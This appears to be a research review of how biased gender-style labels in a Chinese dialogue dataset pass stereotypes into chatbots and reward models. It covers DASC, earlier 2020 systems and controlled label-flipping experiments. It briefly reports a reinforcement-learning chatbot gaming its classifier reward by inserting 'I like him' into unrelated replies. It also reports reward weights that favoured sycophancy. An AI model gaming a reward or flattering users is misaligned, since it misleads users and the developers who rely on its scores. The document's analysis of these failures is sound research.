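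People seem to agree about gender style even without a definition. When five annotators rated chatbot replies for Su and colleagues, their agreement on gender style was 0.654 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the quality of the same replies was lower, at 0.442. Either explicit statements such as "I am a man" or a stereotype that everyone shares would produce high agreement on style.

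### Which clues people overuse

To find out which clues mislead people, researchers need texts whose authors have stated their gender. In *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016) studied 2,607 Twitter users who had identified themselves as male or female elsewhere online. Nine paid raters in the United States read 20 tweets by each user and guessed the user's gender. Individual guesses were right 75.7% of the time and majority votes 85.8%. Accuracy rose with the number of votes counted per user, up to about five, and then hardly changed, as one would expect if raters mostly shared the remaining mistakes.

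Flekova and colleagues then grouped words into topics and compared how strongly each topic correlated with the raters' guesses and with the writers' actual gender. The table shows the strength of some of these correlations, from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

| Words in the topic | Associated with | Correlation with guessed gender | Correlation with actual gender |
|---|---|---|---|
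| guns, planes, riot, weapons, soldiers | men | 0.251 | 0.165 |
| war, action, army, battle, zone | men | 0.323 | 0.263 |
| ceo, warren | men | 0.240 | 0.160 |
| cleaning, laundry, packing, dishes, washing | women | 0.350 | 0.307 |
| shopping, home, spend, packed, grocery | women | 0.326 | 0.301 |

For every topic that misled them, the raters correctly judged which gender wrote about it more but overestimated how strongly it indicated gender. Men in the sample wrote more about soldiers, for example, and women more about laundry. The raters exaggerated the link much more for soldiers than for shopping. Part of this exaggeration may come from the measurement, because the average of nine guesses varies more finely than a choice between two categories. However, the topics still predicted the raters' guesses after the researchers controlled for actual gender.

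The study also tested whether a classifier would learn the raters' exaggeration. Flekova and colleagues trained two classifiers on the same tweets by 2,607 users, one using the raters' majority votes as labels and the other using the gender the users had stated. They tested both on other users whose gender they knew. The classifier trained on stated gender was right 85.3% of the time, and the one trained on the raters' guesses was right 83.4% of the time. The difference came mostly from men misclassified as women, who made up 9.9% of all test users with the classifier trained on guesses and 6.9% with the other. The raters had also mistaken men for women more often than the reverse, and the classifier trained on their guesses did so by a wider margin.

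This comparison is the most direct evidence for the first step of the suspected mechanism, in which labels affect the classifier, because only the labels differed. The effect was real but small, and its size may not apply to single replies in Chinese because the raters judged whole accounts and had no neutral option.

Annotators label gender more accurately when they label only the texts they feel sure about. Sikdar, Sachdeva and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews*, asked three volunteers to infer each reviewer's gender from the text of 300 Amazon reviews. Judging by the user names, women had written 168 of the reviews and men 132. The volunteers could answer "definitely" or "probably" for either gender, and the majority answer counted.

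The volunteers reached no majority on 55 reviews. When the majority said "definitely", it was right 52 times out of 53, compared with 152 times out of 192 (79%) when it said "probably". The volunteers mistook 29 men for women and only 12 women for men. Flekova and colleagues found the same tendency, but Nguyen and colleagues' players made the two mistakes equally often.

The "very unlikely" rule in the Chinese dataset is closer to "definitely" than to "probably", so the dataset's gendered labels may match the authors' gender quite well. Accurate labels can still rely on stereotypes, since an annotator who sees the word "soldier" and answers "male" will usually be right.

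### From a balanced dataset to ordinary conversation

The classifier was trained on a dataset in which 51% of replies had a gendered label, but it labelled only 6% of replies as gendered in the next corpus. Su and colleagues balanced the training data because a classifier trained almost entirely on neutral replies can score well by labelling everything neutral. However, this balancing also builds in an assumption that gendered replies are far more common than they are.

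In the training data, the odds of a gendered reply against a neutral one were 1.06 to 1. In the original sample of 200,000, they were about 0.086 to 1, if every reply without an agreed gendered label counts as neutral. By Bayes' rule, the classifier's odds are about twelve times too high for ordinary conversation. A reply it scores as 50% likely to be gendered should score about 7.5%. Su and colleagues don't mention a correction for this.

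The accuracy of 91.7% is also weak evidence that the gendered labels in the large corpus are correct. Suppose the classifier gives a gendered label to 3% of neutral replies (an invented figure). In the balanced dataset, this would be 450 replies, compared with almost 16,000 that people had labelled as gendered. In the large corpus, with perhaps 4.4 million neutral replies, it would be about 132,000, almost half of all gendered labels.

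The classifier would be most likely to make these mistakes on neutral replies that share words with the gendered examples, as replies with stereotyped content are likely to do. If even a modest number of training examples about soldiers were labeled male, the classifier could label many neutral remarks about the army as male. Automatic annotation may therefore strengthen a stereotype that was weak in the original labels. DASC's automatic labels could have the same problem.

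The ratio of female to male labels also rose, from about two to one in the training data to three to one in the large corpus. The corpus may contain proportionally more women, or the classifier may err more often toward the female label. Having people check a random sample of the automatic labels and record the reason for each judgement would help to separate these explanations.

### Speaking about, to and as a gender

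A single gender label can mix up the speaker's gender with that of other people in the conversation. "My husband is a soldier" mentions a man but probably comes from a woman. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, therefore give each sentence three gender labels: one for the person it is *about*, one for the person it is spoken *to*, and one for the person the speaker speaks *as*. Each can be masculine, feminine, neutral or unknown. Gender style in the Chinese dataset corresponds to "as".

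Dinan and colleagues trained their classifiers on eight existing datasets and took the gender labels from whatever information was available. For Wikipedia biographies they counted pronouns. For film subtitles they used characters' names and words such as "daughter", and for Yelp reviews they used the most confident predictions of an earlier classifier. When they did not know the gender of a speaker or addressee, they assigned one at random and kept switching it during training, so that the model would learn to treat such sentences as undecided.

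For testing, crowdworkers rewrote lines of conversation so that a reader could tell the gender in one of the three senses. A classifier trained on all three was right 78% of the time for "to", 72% for "as" and 63% for "about", where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained only on "about" was right 70% of the time for "about" but 44% for "to". The clues evidently differ between the senses, so a classifier trained on one can be useless for another.

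The scheme makes clear whose gender a label describes, but doesn't separate stated gender from stereotype. Dinan and colleagues tried to capture that difference by asking crowdworkers how confident they were that others would guess the same gender. In one published example, the original speaker is a chef. To make the speaker a man, the crowdworker changed the speaker to a chef and NFL player, and marked this gender-biased label "certain". Dinan and colleagues themselves use football to illustrate the problem, since more men than women play it but a player need not be a man.

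Another example contains a different kind of mistake. A bee farmer called Alexsandro addresses someone as "ma'am", and the label marks the *speaker* as a woman, again with certainty. "Ma'am" shows the addressee's gender, so annotators can confuse the three senses even when the task is built around them. The task also encouraged stereotypes, because the crowdworkers had to make a gender guessable and an occupation is an easy way to do that. At least two thirds of the crowdworkers were men, which Dinan and colleagues acknowledge may have introduced further bias.

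Text can also carry gender associations without stating a gender. When Dinan and colleagues removed names and explicitly gendered words from Wikipedia biographies, a classifier could still sort them into masculine, feminine and neutral with 73% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full text. Most of the biographies with the highest masculine scores were of composers and conductors, and many of those with the highest feminine scores were of mid-20th-century actresses. If words like "he" and "husband" were deleted from the training data, a classifier would therefore have little to learn from besides occupations and other topics.

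### Whether gender style is a legitimate attribute

Some of the disagreement about these labels is about whether a chatbot should have a gender style at all. Su and colleagues defend gender styles on the grounds of consistency. They write that, in industrial use, people are more satisfied with a chatbot and talk to it for longer if its style fits its character, whether that character is male, female, optimistic or humorous, but they give no figures for this. They also regard a male-style reply from a chatbot with a female character as a failure.

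But their idea of gender style covers more than consistency. Their example is an imagined chatbot replying to a suggestion to leave town for the weekend. The male version says "bro" and brings his "buddies", while the female version finds the idea sweet and brings her "besties". Both replies are consistent with the character, but many men and women wouldn't say either one.

Designers can answer that a character's style is supposed to be recognisable. *Controlling Human Perception of Basic User Traits* (Preoţiuc-Pietro, Chandra Guntuku and Ungar, 2017) is a pilot study of how far text can control the gender and age that readers perceive. It was motivated partly by the fact that automated agents did not adapt their language to the people they talked to. Flekova and colleagues point out that, for applications that interact with people, labels based on perceived gender are more suitable than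 labels based on authors' actual gender. On this view, the stereotype is part of the attribute, not an error in the label. If users associate soldiers with men, a male character who talks about the army is doing what the designer wanted.

Nguyen and colleagues object to treating gender as a fixed property that language reveals. Drawing on sociolinguistics, the study of language in society, they argue that gender is partly something people do through language. In their game, players' guesses placed Twitter users along a continuum, not in two separate groups. One 40-year-old woman was tweeting about the fall of the Dutch cabinet, and only 46% of players recognised her as a woman. A system with one male and one female style cannot represent most of this variation. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models trained on two fixed categories learn stereotypical behaviour, even if the models predict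 most people's gender correctly.

Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, treats assigning people to gender categories as an ethical decision that researchers should think through, and proposes four guidelines for doing so. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) argues more broadly that most research on gender bias in language models adopts a "folk understanding" of gender, compares only women and men, and treats bias against other people as a separate subject. The Chinese dataset fits this description because it has no label for anyone else, and its "neutral" label means only that a reply doesn't sound male or female.

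Some critics would still let a system control gender, but to counter stereotypes. *Adhering Steering and Queering Treatment of Gender in Natural Language Generation* (2020) sets out three options for developers of text generators such as chatbots. They can remove gender attributes, steer gender differences away from the norm, or unsettle stereotypes. The second option could use DASC's method with the labels reversed, which would make a female character more likely to mention the army.

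As a compromise, Dinan and colleagues suggest that a developer could give a chatbot a particular personality and leave its "as" style alone, while making sure that it speaks to and about everyone in a similar way. This would prevent the chatbot from treating users differently by gender, but it would not change a male character who is always a soldier, because that stereotype is in the "as" style.

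The case for consistency seems sound, but it supports much less than gender style as these systems implement it. A character with a wife should not acquire a husband two messages later, and a developer can prevent that by keeping a record of facts about the character, without favouring some occupations over others. The Chinese classifier labels 94% of replies in ordinary conversation as having no gender style, so a consistent character could answer most messages neutrally. Weighted decoding with a fixed control strength favours words that score as male or female at every step of every reply, including those where gender is irrelevant.

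## Case reports: chatbots trained on the same gender labels

Three published chatbots that learned gender style from the Chinese dataset have produced stereotyped replies. Two date from 2020, and the third is DASC. They generate text in quite different ways but share a source of labels, so the labels are a plausible cause. But few examples have been published, and DASC's evaluation makes it hard to tell how often its stereotypes occur or where they come from.

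### The 2020 chatbots

Su and colleagues used their gender labels to compare several chatbots. One of them, a baseline called Polite-RL, was trained with reinforcement learning. It generated replies, and a BERT classifier that the researchers had trained on the human labels scored each finished reply for the requested gender. The higher the score, the more training increased the chance of that reply.

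A chatbot trained this way learned to repeat "I like him" as a shortcut in female-style replies. Su and colleagues explain that the female-style classifier gave the sentence a high score. Asked what it did in the morning, the chatbot replied in female style, "I went to the school. I like him. I like him." When a user mentioned getting up around five every day, the female-style reply again ended with "I like him" twice. The male-style reply told the user to keep sleeping and added, "I am a straight man and I like you."

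The phrase "I like him" suggests that the speaker is a woman only if one assumes that people who like a man are women. An ordinary language model would be unlikely to add it to a reply about school, so the reward almost certainly caused it. The phrase is therefore good evidence that an association in the gender classifier can affect the generated text. Women on these sites may really write "I like him" more often than men do, so the phrase doesn't show that the annotators labelled anything wrongly.

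Five human annotators rated how well the replies expressed the requested style, from 1 (a conflicting style) to 5 (a very strong one), with 3 meaning no obvious style. Polite-RL averaged 4.58 for male replies and 3.63 for female ones. Perhaps "I like him" seemed less clearly female to the annotators than the classifier's scores implied, whereas "I am a straight man" is unmistakably male. This is a guess, because the ratings are averages over many replies. The shortcut also made the replies worse. Polite-RL scored 2.32 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.19 for a chatbot with no style control.

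Su and colleagues designed their own method, IG-RL, to prevent such shortcuts. During training, the model can change only the words in a real reply that are strongly associated with a style, and has to keep the rest. In their example, "My husband and his friends" becomes "My wife and her friends". To find these words, they use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word and a style occur together than they would by chance:

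PMI(word; style) = log [P(word, style) / (P(word) · P(style))]

A word counts as stylistic if its PMI is at least three quarters of the highest PMI of any word for that style. The highest possible value belongs to a word that occurs only in replies with that style, and a corpus of millions of replies almost certainly contains some. The rule then simplifies to:

P(style | word) ≥ P(style)^(1/4)

In the large corpus, 1.49% of replies have the male label and 4.51% have the female one, which gives thresholds of about 35% and 46%. "Husband" should easily pass the female threshold. But "soldier" would count as a male word if 35% of the replies containing it had the male label, for whatever reason. The rule uses only the labels, so it can't distinguish a marker of the speaker's gender from a stereotype.

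The published IG-RL examples mark gender explicitly. The female reply about getting up early begins "I am a woman", and the speaker in the male reply calls himself "your bro".

*Prototype-to-Style*, the second 2020 system, starts from an existing reply to a similar message. It removes the stylistic words using the same PMI rule, then writes a new reply in the requested style. In one example, a user says the work isn't tiring because everything is for money, and the retrieved reply is that people want higher salaries. In male style, the chatbot tells a "buddy" to hurry up and give "your bro" a raise. In female style, it writes, "I hope our boyfriends can get higher salaries." Both versions mark the speaker's gender, assuming that people with boyfriends are women, but the female version also shifts the higher salaries from the speaker to boyfriends.

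The other published example is about dreams. In the male reply, the speaker complains of recent nightmares and calls the user "buddy". In the female reply, the speaker has nightmares on the days before her period. Menstruation is much stronger evidence of the speaker's gender than an occupation is. But the chatbot still changed the content as well as the style, because it gave a biological cause only for the woman's nightmares.

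This system uses no classifier while generating text. It learns a vector for each style from the labelled replies, and training gives stylistic words 20% more weight than others. The labels can therefore influence what a chatbot writes without weighted decoding, although the language model's pretraining on Chinese news could also have led it to associate men with earning money. Su and colleagues present the examples as successes and do not discuss stereotypes. The examples use only two messages, both chosen by the researchers, so we cannot estimate how common such replies are.

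One of Su and colleagues' results suggests that stock phrases were widespread. When they tested the chatbots on messages from a different corpus, the quality of several systems dropped sharply but the style scores hardly changed. They suggest that a model can express a style with characteristic phrases while ignoring the message. A gender stereotype could serve as such a phrase, because it gets a good style score in almost any conversation.

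### DASC's experiment and its human raters

Zhang, Wu and Zhu trained DASC on DuLemon, a Chinese collection of conversations in which people talk about themselves. It has 352,999 utterances for training, 2,439 for development and 2,412 for testing. They labeled gender with a classifier based on MacBERT, a Chinese variant of BERT, and trained on the 2020 data. A second MacBERT classifier labeled emotion. Personal conversations suit an experiment on style, but they also give a chatbot many chances to mention an occupation. In one published example, a user mentions being an ordinary actor, and DASC, set to neutral style, replies that it used to act too but now has an office job.

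Zhang and colleagues compared DASC with four other systems built on the same Chinese language model. For each test conversation, they requested the gender style, emotion and question form that the real reply was labeled with, and measured how often each system's reply matched the request. The table shows the results for emotion and gender side by side.

| Method | Gender, classifier (whole test set) | Gender, raters (100 contexts) | Emotion, classifier (whole test set) | Emotion, raters (100 contexts) |
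|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (no control) | 68.49% | 80% | 46.31% | 55% |
| Rerank | 75.46% | 81% | 54.93% | 62% |
| CTRL (control codes) | 85.32% | 85% | 77.49% | 82% |
| Director | 95.81% | 87% | 86.73% | 87% |
| DASC | 95.85% | 88% | 86.07% | 88% |

The classifier and the raters did not grade the same sample, so the columns are not directly comparable. Emotions in the test set were extremely unevenly distributed, and Zhang and colleagues chose the 100 contexts to balance them: 21 with no emotion, 16 each for sadness, disgust, happiness and liking, and five each for anger, surprise and fear. They don't report how many of the 100 requests were for male, female or neutral style. If neutral requests were more common than in the full test set, that alone could raise or lower the gender scores.

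For gender, the raters gave the two weighted-decoding systems lower scores than the classifier did. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to neutral content that fits a gender prototype, "like soldier for male and baby-carer for female". The raters, two extensively trained volunteers proficient in Chinese, did not accept such content as expressing gender style.

The table alone can't establish that weighted decoding made stereotyping worse, even though only its scores fell clearly. The raters could have disagreed with the classifier at the same rates for every method. Suppose the classifier's accuracy was the same on the 100 contexts as on the full test set, and that for every method the raters accepted 89% of the replies the classifier accepted and 60% of those it rejected. The methods' scores from the raters would then be 80%, 82%, 85%, 88% and 88%, all within about one point of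 the real ones. On these assumptions, the raters were no more likely to reject DASC's classifier-approved replies than those of the uncontrolled baseline. The two rates are chosen to fit the scores, so the match doesn't prove that the raters judged this way.

Stereotypes may partly explain why the raters accepted many replies that the classifier rejected. If a system is asked for a neutral reply and mentions the army, a biased classifier labels the reply male and therefore wrong, but a rater who considers the army neutral marks it correct. The same bias could therefore lower a system's classifier score on neutral requests and raise it on male ones.

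The human scores are also imprecise. With 100 contexts, a score of 88% has a margin of error of roughly six points. The two raters' agreement on gender was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, a two-rater measure similar to Fleiss' kappa. Given how often they accepted replies overall, this implies that they disagreed on about 9% of replies. That is as large as the gap between the classifier's score for DASC and the raters' score.

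Raters rejected about 12% of DASC's replies on gender, so at most about 12% of its replies can have failed because of the kind of stereotyping they described. Stereotyped replies could be more common than that, because a reply that mentions both the barracks and "my wife" would count as correctly male.

### Grading with the classifier that made the labels

The same MacBERT gender classifier labelled DASC's training conversations and graded its replies. If biased labels had trained the classifier to associate soldiers with men, it would pass that association on to DASC. It would then mark a reply about being a soldier as correctly male, so the evaluation would miss the error.

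The score can also reward stereotypes over neutral language. If the request is for male style, the classifier marks a sensible reply that anyone might have written as neutral, and therefore wrong. The same reply would count as correct if it mentioned a soldier. Polite-RL's training used this kind of score as a reward and raised it until "I like him" appeared in unrelated replies. DASC's training did not use the grader's score as a reward, but it could still learn from the grader's labels.

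This may have affected Zhang and colleagues' comparison with ChatGPT too. They instructed gpt-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, to reply in the voice of a given gender and emotion. According to the classifier, its replies had the correct gender style 69.49% of the time, barely above the 68.49% of the baseline, which had received no request. Zhang and colleagues took this as a failure of control, but some of the apparent failure may have been ordinary language that the classifier did not recognise as male or female. They report no human ratings of ChatGPT's replies that could settle this.

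The usual precaution is to score the text with a classifier that did not steer it. *Mix and Match* (2022), which describes a method that steers text with existing classifiers, reports accuracy on the steering classifier but treats a high score there as expected. For a fairer comparison with other methods, it also reports scores from external classifiers not used in generation. Zhang and colleagues reported no such external score for gender.

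A separate classifier doesn't always change the result. *Attribute Alignment* (2021) compares an external sentiment classifier trained on IMDB film reviews with an internal one trained on part of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and finds that they gave similar results on the generated texts, so grading with the internal one was apparently harmless there. But both datasets consist of opinions about films, and classifiers trained on similar texts can share a bias. For gender style, a second classifier trained on the same 2020 labels would probably classify text about soldiers the same way as the first. An external classifier helps only if its labels come from people who do not count an occupation as evidence of gender.

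Bing and Shao used a large language model, Claude Opus 4.7, as an additional judge of 20 texts from each system they compared, because their benchmark's official classifier tended to give default answers when the text was badly degraded. Claude rated none of the 20 texts from their failed method as a fluent review. It rated nine as repetitive or meaningless strings and 11 as grammatical but off the subject. The texts matched an average of 0.80 of the three requested attributes, less than the 1.2 or so expected by chance, because many expressed no attribute at all, whereas a classifier that has to choose a category can assign an attribute even to such text.

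The Chinese gender classifier has a neutral category, so it could in principle avoid this mistake. A language model would be a less reliable judge of gender style than it was of restaurant reviews, since most of the models Ngo and colleagues tested also associated occupations with gender. It would at least need instructions to distinguish evidence of the speaker's gender from stereotyped content.

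When Zhang and colleagues did their work, Tencent AI Lab, which released the 2020 gender data, had already released a better-suited dataset called KvPI. It records whether a reply is consistent with a profile of the speaker, including gender. A grader trained on it could check whether a reply contradicts the character's gender instead of whether it sounds male or female. "My husband is waiting" may conflict with a male profile, depending on how the annotators treated same-sex couples, but "I work in an office" does not. The grader would not penalise neutral replies, but it would need its own check for occupational stereotypes.

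### Human labels or a classifier's labels?

Zhang and colleagues write that they trained the gender classifier on the dataset Su and colleagues released, which could mean either of two datasets. Tencent AI Lab's release page lists two under "Gender-Specific Chat", and Su and colleagues had announced that they would publish both the 30,894 replies labelled by people and the 4.5 million pairs labelled by their BERT classifier.

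Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has a copy of the README from DASC's public code repository. The README gives commands for training DASC and names the notebooks for generating and evaluating replies, but it doesn't describe how the gender classifier was trained or on which data. The copy lists the last update as November 2023, a month before Zhang and colleagues presented DASC at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

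The reported accuracy of 94.98% suggests that Zhang and colleagues used the human-labelled data, unless they rebalanced the larger, automatically labelled dataset first. On the human-labelled data, a classifier that always answered "neutral" would be right only 49% of the time, and BERT had reached 91.7%, so 94.98% is plausible for a newer model. On the automatically labelled data, always answering "neutral" would be right 94% of the time, so 94.98% would be a poor result, especially for a model that only had to imitate another classifier.

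If they did use the automatic labels, the gender information went through two classifiers before reaching DASC. BERT learned from human labels, MacBERT from BERT's labels, and DASC from MacBERT's. MacBERT's 94.98% accuracy would then measure how often it agreed with BERT, and BERT's mistakes would count as correct answers.

Even one round of automatic annotation can turn a weak association into a strong one. Suppose annotators labelled 60% of replies about life in the barracks male and 40% neutral, and nothing else in the replies explained the difference. A well-trained classifier would give each reply a 60% probability of being male. If automatic annotation keeps only the most probable label, it labels every such reply male, and the next model learns that barracks and male style always go together. A second round can't strengthen this association further, though it would still add the first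 classifier's other mistakes. The uncertainty about the source of the labels therefore matters for tracing errors back to the annotators, but DASC's labels could be more stereotyped than the human ones in either case.

### Other explanations for the soldiers and baby-carers

In their ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues write that the model "may resort to gender stereotypes" and suggest biased labels only as a possible reason. This caution is appropriate because they did not test the explanation. They did not count the stereotyped replies, compare the five methods on them, train DASC with different labels, or try any of the remedies they proposed.

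The requests may offer another explanation, because each requested gender style came from the automatic label of the real reply. If that reply was about the army and the classifier wrongly labelled it male, DASC was asked for a male reply too. The conversation was probably already about the army, so even a chatbot that ignored the request might have mentioned soldiers. A rater would then see a soldier in a reply meant to be male and reject it as a stereotype. In this case, the label's bias would have affected the request rather than the chatbot's choice of words.

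Comparing DASC with the uncontrolled baseline could help to separate these possibilities. If DASC mentioned soldiers much more often than the baseline did in the same conversations, the steering would be the likelier source; if the rates were similar, it would have added little. Zhang and colleagues had both sets of replies but reported only overall accuracy, and they did not say which systems produced the replies they described about soldiers and baby-carers.

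The stereotype could also come from a skewed but correctly labelled dataset, or from the pretrained language model. Zhang and colleagues, in describing the stereotyped occupations, cite a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues on word embeddings, which are numerical representations of words learned from ordinary text. Those embeddings had picked up gender stereotypes about occupations without any gender labels.

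Zhang and colleagues came close to the right comparison in a robustness test in the DASC paper. They took 100 conversations and requested each of eight emotions in turn, which gave 800 replies per system. DASC expressed the requested emotion 65.38% of the time, down from 86.07% when the request matched the real reply. CTRL's rate fell from 77.49% to 43.38%. Much of the apparent control in the main experiment evidently came from requests that already suited the conversation.

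Zhang and colleagues kept gender fixed in this test because, they note, the context sometimes determines it. But the context often leaves the speaker's gender open, and for those conversations they could have requested male, female and neutral replies. If soldiers appeared mainly in the male replies and baby-carers in the female ones, the gender setting would have to be the cause, because the conversation would be the same.

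The 2020 chatbots make the suspicion about the labels somewhat more credible. Polite-RL shows that a classifier trained on the human labels associated women with liking men, and that optimising its score put this association into the text. A chatbot that learned from the automatic labels produced the reply about boyfriends' salaries, which contains a stereotype about earning. However, the three cases are not independent, because they share the same original annotators and their language models all learned from Chinese text that may contain the same stereotypes. Most of the 2020 examples also concern partners, and none gives the speaker a stereotyped occupation like those DASC's raters noticed.

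## Controlled experiments on biased labels and the text they produce

Zhang and colleagues suspected that biased labels caused the stereotyped occupations in DASC's replies, but they did not test this by changing the labels. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *From Constitutions to Control*, but on preference-based fine-tuning instead of weighted decoding. They found that stereotyped labels produce stereotyped text, and that the effect depends heavily on which features the reward model uses. The closest evidence for weighted decoding is older and concerns toxic language.

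### Flipping hiring preferences towards the stereotype

Gaebler and colleagues gave language models a description of a person and two job openings, and asked which job suited the person better. Women made up at least 90% of workers in one occupation and at most 10% in the other, according to US employment figures for 2025. Each description came in two versions that differed only in the person's name (such as Jennifer or Matthew) and pronouns. A recommendation counted as stereotyped if it matched a woman with the mostly female occupation or a man with the mostly male one. A model that ignored the name and pronouns would choose the same job for both versions, so half of its recommendations would be stereotyped.

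Each label in this experiment is a preference between two responses that recommend different jobs. The language models themselves supplied the preferences by choosing the response that better fitted the principles Anthropic has published for its Claude models. These preferences contained little stereotyping to begin with, with between 52% and 58% favouring the stereotyped job, depending on the model.

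Gaebler and colleagues then flipped each counter-stereotypical preference with probability q, set to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The expected share of stereotyped preferences is 71% to 75% at q = 0.4 and 100% at q = 1. A preference flipped at one value of q stayed flipped at all higher values, so raising q only added stereotyped labels.

The bias could reach the text only through a reward model. The researchers first fine-tuned an existing reward model on 400 of these preferences. They then used it to choose between two prewritten responses for both the male and female versions of 1,000 new cases. They fine-tuned a language model on the 2,000 chosen responses, plus 210 examples of general instruction-following. They repeated this for three language models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) and five neural reward models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

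With neural reward models, GPT-OSS made substantially more stereotyped recommendations as q rose when tested on 200 hiring cases it had not seen in training. Gemma and Qwen gave similar results. Gaebler and colleagues plot the share of stereotyped recommendations at each value of q but don't state percentages. They conclude that these reward models largely reproduced the bias in the labels.

The bias also spread to film recommendations, which the labels never mentioned. Gaebler and colleagues paired films that men had rated more highly than women with films that women had rated more highly, and asked the models which film in each pair to suggest to a named friend. The models fine-tuned on more stereotyped job recommendations also chose films by the friend's gender more often. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following did not consistently decline as q increased,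 so a developer who relied on such tests could have missed the bias.

Only the labels differed from one value of q to the next, which makes this much stronger causal evidence than anything in the DASC experiment. The language model's existing associations can't explain the increase, because they were the same at every value. The main weakness is that each setting had a single training run, so the published margins of error leave out chance differences between runs. But chance seems unlikely to produce the same trend in all three language models.

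Choosing whole responses can also make a bias stronger than it was in the labels. Suppose 73% of preferences favour the stereotyped job and the responses have no other differences that affect the reward model's scores. The model's average training penalty, log(1 + exp(score of rejected response − score of preferred response)), is then smallest when the stereotyped response scores log(0.73/0.27), or about 1, higher than the other. Always selecting the higher-scoring response would therefore produce the stereotyped job every time. Real reward models' scores also depend on how well the job suits the person, which should limit this effect. Automatic annotation has the same weakness when it keeps only the most probable label.

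### Why separately scored criteria passed on less bias

Gaebler and colleagues also built a reward model whose only inputs are a language model's scores for the response on 89 criteria, such as whether it overstates its certainty or gives excessively harsh feedback. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores, with weights learned from the preferences. When they used this reward to choose the training responses, the shares of stereotyped job and film recommendations both changed little as q rose.

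One of the criteria measures whether the model treats people differently because of their demographic group. The grader removes the name and pronouns from the request, gets a new answer, and rates how much the original answer differs from it. If the choice is between dental hygienist and electrician, and the new answer is electrician, then an original recommendation of hygienist gets a high score whether the person is Jennifer or Matthew. The criterion detects a difference in treatment but not its direction, so no weight on it can specifically reward matching women with the mostly female job. Stereotyped preferences can still affect the reward if another criterion correlates with the stereotype.

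Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, derive a more general rule. They consider a model that predicts applicants' scores as well as its features allow, from labels that overrate men. Changing an application so that the applicant appears to be a man instead of a woman changes the predicted score, on average, by:

D = D₀ + (B_m − B_f) × (π_m − π_f)

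D₀ is the change that would occur with unbiased labels. B_m and B_f are the average errors in the labels for men and women. π_m and π_f are the probabilities that the applicant is a man, judging only from the features of the male and female versions, respectively. If the features contain no information about gender, π_m equals π_f and label bias of any size has no effect on D. The rule assumes that the error in a label depends only on the applicant's gender.

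Isley and colleagues tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They raised men's scores and lowered women's, varying the average change from 0 to 2.5 points. They then trained one model on ordinary text embeddings and another on 396 criteria chosen with the admissions staff.

The embeddings revealed gender almost perfectly, with π_m − π_f at 0.91. D₀ was −0.64, so the rule predicted an advantage for men of 1.18 points at b = 1 and 3.91 points at b = 2.5. The observed bias broadly followed these predictions. If the programme had admitted this model's top 20% at b = 2.5, it would have admitted almost no women. The model that used the criteria showed almost no bias at any level.

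Deleting obvious signs of gender from the applications hid the applicants' gender less effectively. The table shows how often a model correctly identified the man in a pair of one man and one woman.

| Features | Man correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of the full application | 99.6% |
| Embeddings after removing names, pronouns and similar signs | 81.3% |
| Scores on 396 criteria | 61.7% |
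| Guessing | 50% |

Models that used embeddings predicted the biased scores more accurately than the model that used the criteria, but they predicted the original scores less accurately. A developer who had only the biased scores would therefore have picked a worse model.

Bias can also arise without biased labels. In D₀, which used the original scores as labels, the embedding model slightly favoured women, although Isley and colleagues found no significant gender difference in the scores once they accounted for the criteria. They suggest that the embeddings missed something relevant to admission that was correlated with gender, and that the model used gender as a substitute. They offer the same possible explanation for an Amazon hiring algorithm that penalised CVs containing the word "women's", a penalty usually blamed on biased hiring records.

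### Could the same remedy work for gender style?

A gender-style classifier can't ignore gender, because its task is to detect it. But the rule still applies if we replace the two gender groups with two occupations, soldier and nurse. B is then the amount by which annotators overrate a speaker's maleness because of the occupation, and π is the probability, given the features, that the speaker is a soldier rather than a nurse. In an invented example, stereotyping makes B 0.3 for soldiers and −0.3 for nurses, a difference of 0.6. If the features reveal occupation well, so that π differs by 0.9 between soldiers and nurses, the classifier's scores would differ by 0.54 because of the stereotype. If π differs by only 0.1, they would differ by 0.06.

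Suitable features might include whether the speaker states a gender, mentions a husband or wife, or uses a gendered form of address. If replacing "soldier" with "nurse" leaves all of these unchanged, the classifier's score can't change either. Unlike correcting labels, this would also block a stereotype that comes from a correctly labelled corpus in which most soldiers are men.

The criteria have to exclude the stereotyped content. In another test, Isley and colleagues gave an unfair advantage to applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The model that used the criteria still treated otherwise identical men and women alike, but the quality of the admitted students fell as the advantage grew, because the subject of study was one of the criteria. Similarly, a gender-style classifier with a criterion for occupation could learn that soldiers are male.

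Computation is another obstacle. Gemma alone produced about 2.35 million grades for Gaebler and colleagues' experiments. Weighted decoding would need new scores for many candidate tokens at every step, so this slow approach is more practical for labelling training data or judging complete replies. A small classifier could learn from those labels, but if it read the full text, it could learn to rely on occupations again wherever they correlated with the labels.

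Gaebler and colleagues' comparison also slightly favored the criteria. They fitted the weights to 200 of the altered hiring preferences and 600 unaltered rankings from other tasks. They fine-tuned the neural reward models, which had already learned from other preference data, on all 400 hiring preferences alone. Some of the difference may therefore come from the weights' weaker exposure to the biased labels. The same contrast appeared in the admissions experiment, where both kinds of model were trained on the same applications, so the choice of features probably accounts for most of the difference.

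Another benefit of separate criteria is that a developer can read the weights. The weights fitted to Gemma's preferences rewarded sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), even though the principles behind those preferences discourage it. Gaebler and colleagues replaced the reward with a penalty, and the fine-tuned models' judgements then depended much less on the user's stated opinion. A classifier like DASC's has no single weight that a developer could find and change to remove an unwanted link between "soldier" and "male".

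### Toxicity classifiers and minority language

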